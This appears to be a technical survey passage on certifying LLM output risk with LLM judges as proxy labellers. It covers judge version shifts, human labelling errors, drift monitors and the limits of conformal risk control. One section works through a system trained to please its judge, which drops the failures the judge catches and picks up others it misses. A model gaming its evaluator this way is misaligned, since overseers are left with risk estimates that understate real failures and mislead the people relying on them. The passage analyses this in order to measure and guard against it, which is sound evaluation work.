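Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested how well corrections to language-model judges carry over between tasks. They fitted a curve that converted a judge's stated confidence into a probability of correctness on one task, then applied it to another. The study covered 13 judges, eight tasks and 1,176 transfers, with correctness determined mostly by automatic rules. Reweighting examples from the first task to resemble the second worked in simulations designed to satisfy the method's assumptions. It failed between the real tasks because a classifier could tell their texts apart perfectly, which left no overlap to reweight.

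Afrin and Shihab also prove that unlabelled data can't solve the problem without further assumptions. Two new tasks can have identical inputs and judge scores but different failure rates. If the rates are 0.25 and 0.75, using the same prediction for both gives an error of at least 0.25 on one of them.

A few labels from the new task helped more than weights. A simple correction fitted to 16 of them did harm in 9% of transfers, compared with 34% for a curve fitted to the old task. Sixteen labels are far too few to certify a 10% limit, so an operator who needs a certificate has to draw a larger random sample from the new cases. *Resolution Is Not Accessibility* (2026) describes a garment classifier that also has to work on images rotated by 20 degrees. Labelling both original and rotated images was enough to assess its errors to the required precision, but no number of labels on the original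 images alone was enough.

When the labels cover only selected cases and come from an older population, *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) corrects for both problems together. Its method assumes that the recorded features explain which cases received labels.

### A judge replaced before or during calibration

The guarantee still holds after a change of judge if the new judge labels both samples, because the correction term then measures the new judge's errors. Only the statistical power changes. Using a different judge for each sample can bias the estimate.

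The operator can fix this without new human labels by running one version of the judge on all the stored outputs, including the 300 that people have checked. A switch partway through is also harmless if the human-labelled outputs are a random subset of the whole stream and each was judged by the same version as the outputs around it, since both samples then contain the same mix of versions. But the operator can't try both versions and keep the lower of the two bounds without allowing for the extra chance of error.

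Using the calibration labels to choose or train the judge also invalidates the correction. In the earlier house-price test by Song and colleagues, when half of the predictor's training labels came from the calibration set, nominal 90% intervals for two of the regression coefficients contained the true value only 51% and 54% of the time.

A newer judge isn't necessarily a better one. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, audited successively larger Qwen3 models and successive MiniMax releases on four datasets. Only two of the 18 comparisons between neighbouring models showed a statistically reliable gain after correction for multiple testing, both for the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters in Qwen3. That step raised accuracy on one dataset from 46% to 62%. No MiniMax release reliably improved on the one before it. Better judges were less sensitive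 to the order of the two answers they compared, but the latest MiniMax model still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the order was reversed.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three models score the same research proposals. They distinguish three kinds of change, which have different effects on a corrected estimate:

- **A shifted scale.** The new Qwen version was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. A uniform shift in a graded score cancels if the new judge scores both samples, but goes straight into the estimate if it scores only one.
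- **A different ranking.** When a new version ranks outputs differently, its correlation with people can rise or fall, so the number of human labels it saves also changes.
- **A loss of resolution.** The new Mistral version gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and 59% of the top 30% changed. Such a judge saves almost no human labels, although the corrected estimate remains valid.

The Mistral model still wrote specific comments on each proposal, so reading its explanations would not have revealed the problem. Zhang and Yang propose making about 200 judge calls on a fixed set of examples to check a new version before using it.

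*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes detecting unannounced changes of judge by having the current judge regularly rescore a fixed set of human-labelled outputs. Since neither the outputs nor their human labels change, a shift in the average gap between judge and human scores must come from the judge. A betting test raises an alarm when the shift is too large to be chance. With 200 such outputs and one rescoring for every five new outputs, the test detected a real change of Gemini version in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. On the first dataset, it raised a false alarm in 3% of streams without a change, compared with 75% for an ordinary significance test repeated after every observation.

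Detecting the change typically took about 500 outputs, so the operator would still have to rejudge every output since the change. A judge that hasn't changed can also start to agree less with people because the cases it judges are different, which *PromptOps* (2026) calls judge drift. The operator can't detect this with the fixed set, and so needs human labels on new outputs too.

### A system trained to please the judge

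Suppose the operator certifies the system in the running example and then trains it further, rewarding answers that the judge passes. The training removes most of the failures that the judge detects but introduces others that it misses. The judge now flags 1% of answers, all of them failures, and misses failures in another 11%. The true risk has risen to 0.12, but the old correction term would give an estimate of 0.02, and the judge's old error rates would give an estimate of about zero.

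New human labels would restore validity, but the judge would be much less useful. Its correlation with the true loss would have fallen from 0.79 to 0.27, and even at the best weight it would add only about 8% to the effective number of labels. The operator can keep more statistical power by calibrating with a different judge, if that judge doesn't make the same mistakes as the training judge.

This outcome isn't inevitable, since Zhang and Yang tested six rounds of revising proposals against a judge and found no moderate or large gains specific to that judge. But their test did not involve training, which can change a system much more than six revisions can.

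Another option is to limit how far the system moves from the calibrated version. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) caps the ratio between each output's new and old probabilities, and calibrates that cap. If no output becomes more than twice as likely and the cases stay the same, the risk can at most double. A certified limit of 0.05 would then become a guaranteed limit of 0.10 after the change, without new labels.

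### When the human labels are wrong

None of the corrections can detect errors in the labels they treat as true. Suppose people pass failures that make up a share $h$ of all outputs and wrongly flag good outputs that make up a share $f$. The corrected estimate then averages

$$E[G]+E[L_{\text{human}}-G]=E[L_{\text{human}}]=R-h+f .$$

The proxy's bias cancels out of the risk estimate, but human labeling errors remain. If labelers miss a fifth of failures and raise no false alarms, a threshold with a true risk of 11% appears to have a risk of 8.8%. With enough labels, this unsafe threshold would pass a 10% limit almost every time. A 10% certificate then allows a true risk of up to 12.5%, or up to 14.3% if labelers miss three failures in ten.

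When human labelers mark good answers as bad, these false alarms only reduce power. If failures are rare, the false alarms can outnumber the failures that labelers miss. For example, if labelers are wrong on 5% of both good and bad answers, a true risk of 0.08 is measured as 0.122, and the operator withholds answers needlessly.

A proxy judge that misses the same errors as people can make the problem harder to notice. When both accept an answer that cites a convincing but invented source, $L_{\text{human}}-G$ is zero and the judge appears to be right. High agreement between the judge and people therefore isn't evidence that either is correct.

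A bound on human error restores the guarantee. If people catch at least a share $t$ of failures, and $U$ is an upper confidence bound on the risk according to their labels, then

$$R\le\frac{U}{t} .$$

Estimating $t$ requires representative failures confirmed by a better method, such as a biopsy or a longer investigation. If people caught 45 of 50 such failures, the exact 95% lower bound on $t$ would be about 0.80, so the risk as judged by people would have to be below 0.08 to certify a 10% limit. With $\delta=0.10$ divided equally between the two bounds, the operator would need about 2,800 human labels for an even chance of certifying the running example's safe threshold. If human labels were perfect, about 300 would be enough.

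Strict limits leave even less room for labeling error. At 95% confidence, certifying a 1% limit takes 299 human labels with no failures. If the labelers might wrongly pass 0.5% of all outputs, it takes 598, and if they might wrongly pass 1%, no number of labels is enough.

Experts sometimes disagree about what counts as a failure. On one dataset that Yang and colleagues used, agreement between people was 0.92, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. On another it was only 0.56, and the best model matched the human labels slightly better than people matched one another. With such labels, the operator has to specify whose judgement the limit refers to. The operator could, for example, define the risk as the probability that a randomly chosen qualified reader would call the output a failure. A single randomly assigned reader then gives an unbiased label for each output, and disagreement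 between readers only adds noise. However, the certificate then covers readers' judgements, which can be wrong about whether an output is correct.

Using several readers reduces misses if their errors are independent. Suppose each of three readers misses 20% of failures and flags 2% of good answers. A majority vote misses about 10% of failures. Counting an answer as a failure when any reader flags it reduces this to 0.8%, but it also adds false alarms. At a true risk of 0.08, these raise the measured rate to about 0.13, so the safe threshold would fail. If the readers all miss the same failures, adding more readers doesn't help. When nobody can verify an output, the safe choice is again to count it as a failure.

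### Prediction-powered risk monitoring

Because conditions can change after certification, an operator may want a monitor that raises an alarm when the risk rises. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) presented one for human-labelled data. It ignores changes in the data that do little harm to performance, and checking it repeatedly doesn't raise the false-alarm rate. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, ICML 2026) added proxy labels.

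In each round the operator collects a few human labels and more proxy labels, all from current cases. If $R_s$ is the risk in round $s$, the monitor tracks the running risk

$$\bar R_t=\frac{1}{t}\sum_{s=1}^{t}R_s .$$

It works as follows:

1. Before deployment, compute an upper bound $U_0$ on the original risk $R_0$ that fails with probability at most $\delta_1$. Zhang and colleagues use the block method with the betting bound.
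2. In each round, compute the corrected estimate $\hat R_s$ with a proxy weight learned only from earlier rounds. It is therefore unbiased for $R_s$.
3. Rescale the estimates to lie between 0 and 1 and subtract a margin from their average. This gives a lower bound on the running risk,
$$\mathrm{LCB}_t=\frac{1}{t}\sum_{s=1}^{t}\hat R_s-\frac{u(V_t)}{t} ,$$
where $V_t$ sums the squared differences between each estimate and the average of the earlier ones, and the function $u$ makes the bound hold in all rounds at once with probability at least $1-\delta_2$.
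4. Raise the alarm when $\mathrm{LCB}_t>U_0+\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the increase in risk that the operator will tolerate.

If both bounds hold and the running risk has never exceeded $R_0+\epsilon$, then

$$\mathrm{LCB}_t\le\bar R_t\le R_0+\epsilon\le U_0+\epsilon$$

in every round, so there is no alarm. The probability of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most $\delta_1+\delta_2$, however bad the proxy is. Changing the judge between rounds is also harmless, because each round corrects its own proxy labels.

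Zhang and colleagues tested the monitor with one human label and 15 proxy labels per round, and a total false-alarm allowance of 25%. In one test, a small language model answered questions that became harder after round 200, and its running risk passed the tolerated level at round 280. The alarm came at about round 500, compared with about 530 for a monitor using only human labels, so the proxy labels shortened the delay by roughly 12%. In a test with increasingly noisy images, the running risk passed the tolerated level at round 600, and the alarm came at about round 760 with proxy labels and 800 with only human labels. A monitor with no human labels never raised the alarm during that test.

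The alarm came earlier with a better judge, at about round 450 on average with GPT-4.1 and about round 509 with the weakest judge. Using full weight instead of a learned weight delayed these alarms to rounds 461 and 528. The gains are modest partly because the corrected estimate has a wider range than a loss, as in the block method. At full weight, rescaling shrinks the gap between the running risk and the alarm level to a third of its size.

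A system can be unsafe even if no alarm has been raised, because the guarantee limits false alarms, not missed ones. A long history can also hide a recent change. If the risk was 0.08 for 1,000 rounds and then jumped to 0.20, the running average of the risk would take another 200 rounds to reach 0.10, and even a monitor with perfect information would not raise an alarm before then.

### When certification is impossible

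Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, studies limits that no choice of bound can remove. Let $\mu$ be the system's failure rate if it answered everything, and let $p$ be the share of answers that it releases. To meet the limit, released failures can make up at most $\alpha p$ of all cases, and withheld failures can make up at most $1-p$. Hence $\mu\le\alpha p+(1-p)$, which gives

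$$1-p\ge\frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha} .$$

The left side is the share of answers that the system must withhold. To meet a 10% limit, a system that fails on 24% of cases has to withhold at least 15.6% of its answers, and one that fails on 42% has to withhold at least 35.6%. In practice a system usually has to withhold more, because it reaches this minimum only if every withheld answer is a failure. Proxy labels can't lower the minimum, because it depends on the true failure rate rather than on how precisely the operator knows that rate.

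Kotte tested three bounds on 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and risk limit, with limits of 5% to 20%. The most powerful bound, a betting bound, certified 80 combinations. Many of the other combinations failed because the models made too many errors to meet the limit.

Kotte also calibrated thresholds on one dataset and used them on another. The limit was 10%, and the models' average loss on the second dataset was between 40% and 84%. The risk among released answers exceeded the limit in 14 of 16 transfers. A method that adjusts the threshold after each observed error did no better at any of seven step sizes, and in the few cases that met the limit, almost all answers were withheld.

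Kotte proves that if the data can change arbitrarily and a procedure receives outcomes only for the answers it releases, it can't guarantee staying within the limit at all times unless it releases nothing. Before its first release it has no outcomes, so it can't distinguish a system that is usually right from one that always fails. A monitor that also received the true losses on withheld answers stayed within the limit in all 16 transfers. On other data where the limit was achievable, it still released 65–97% of answers.
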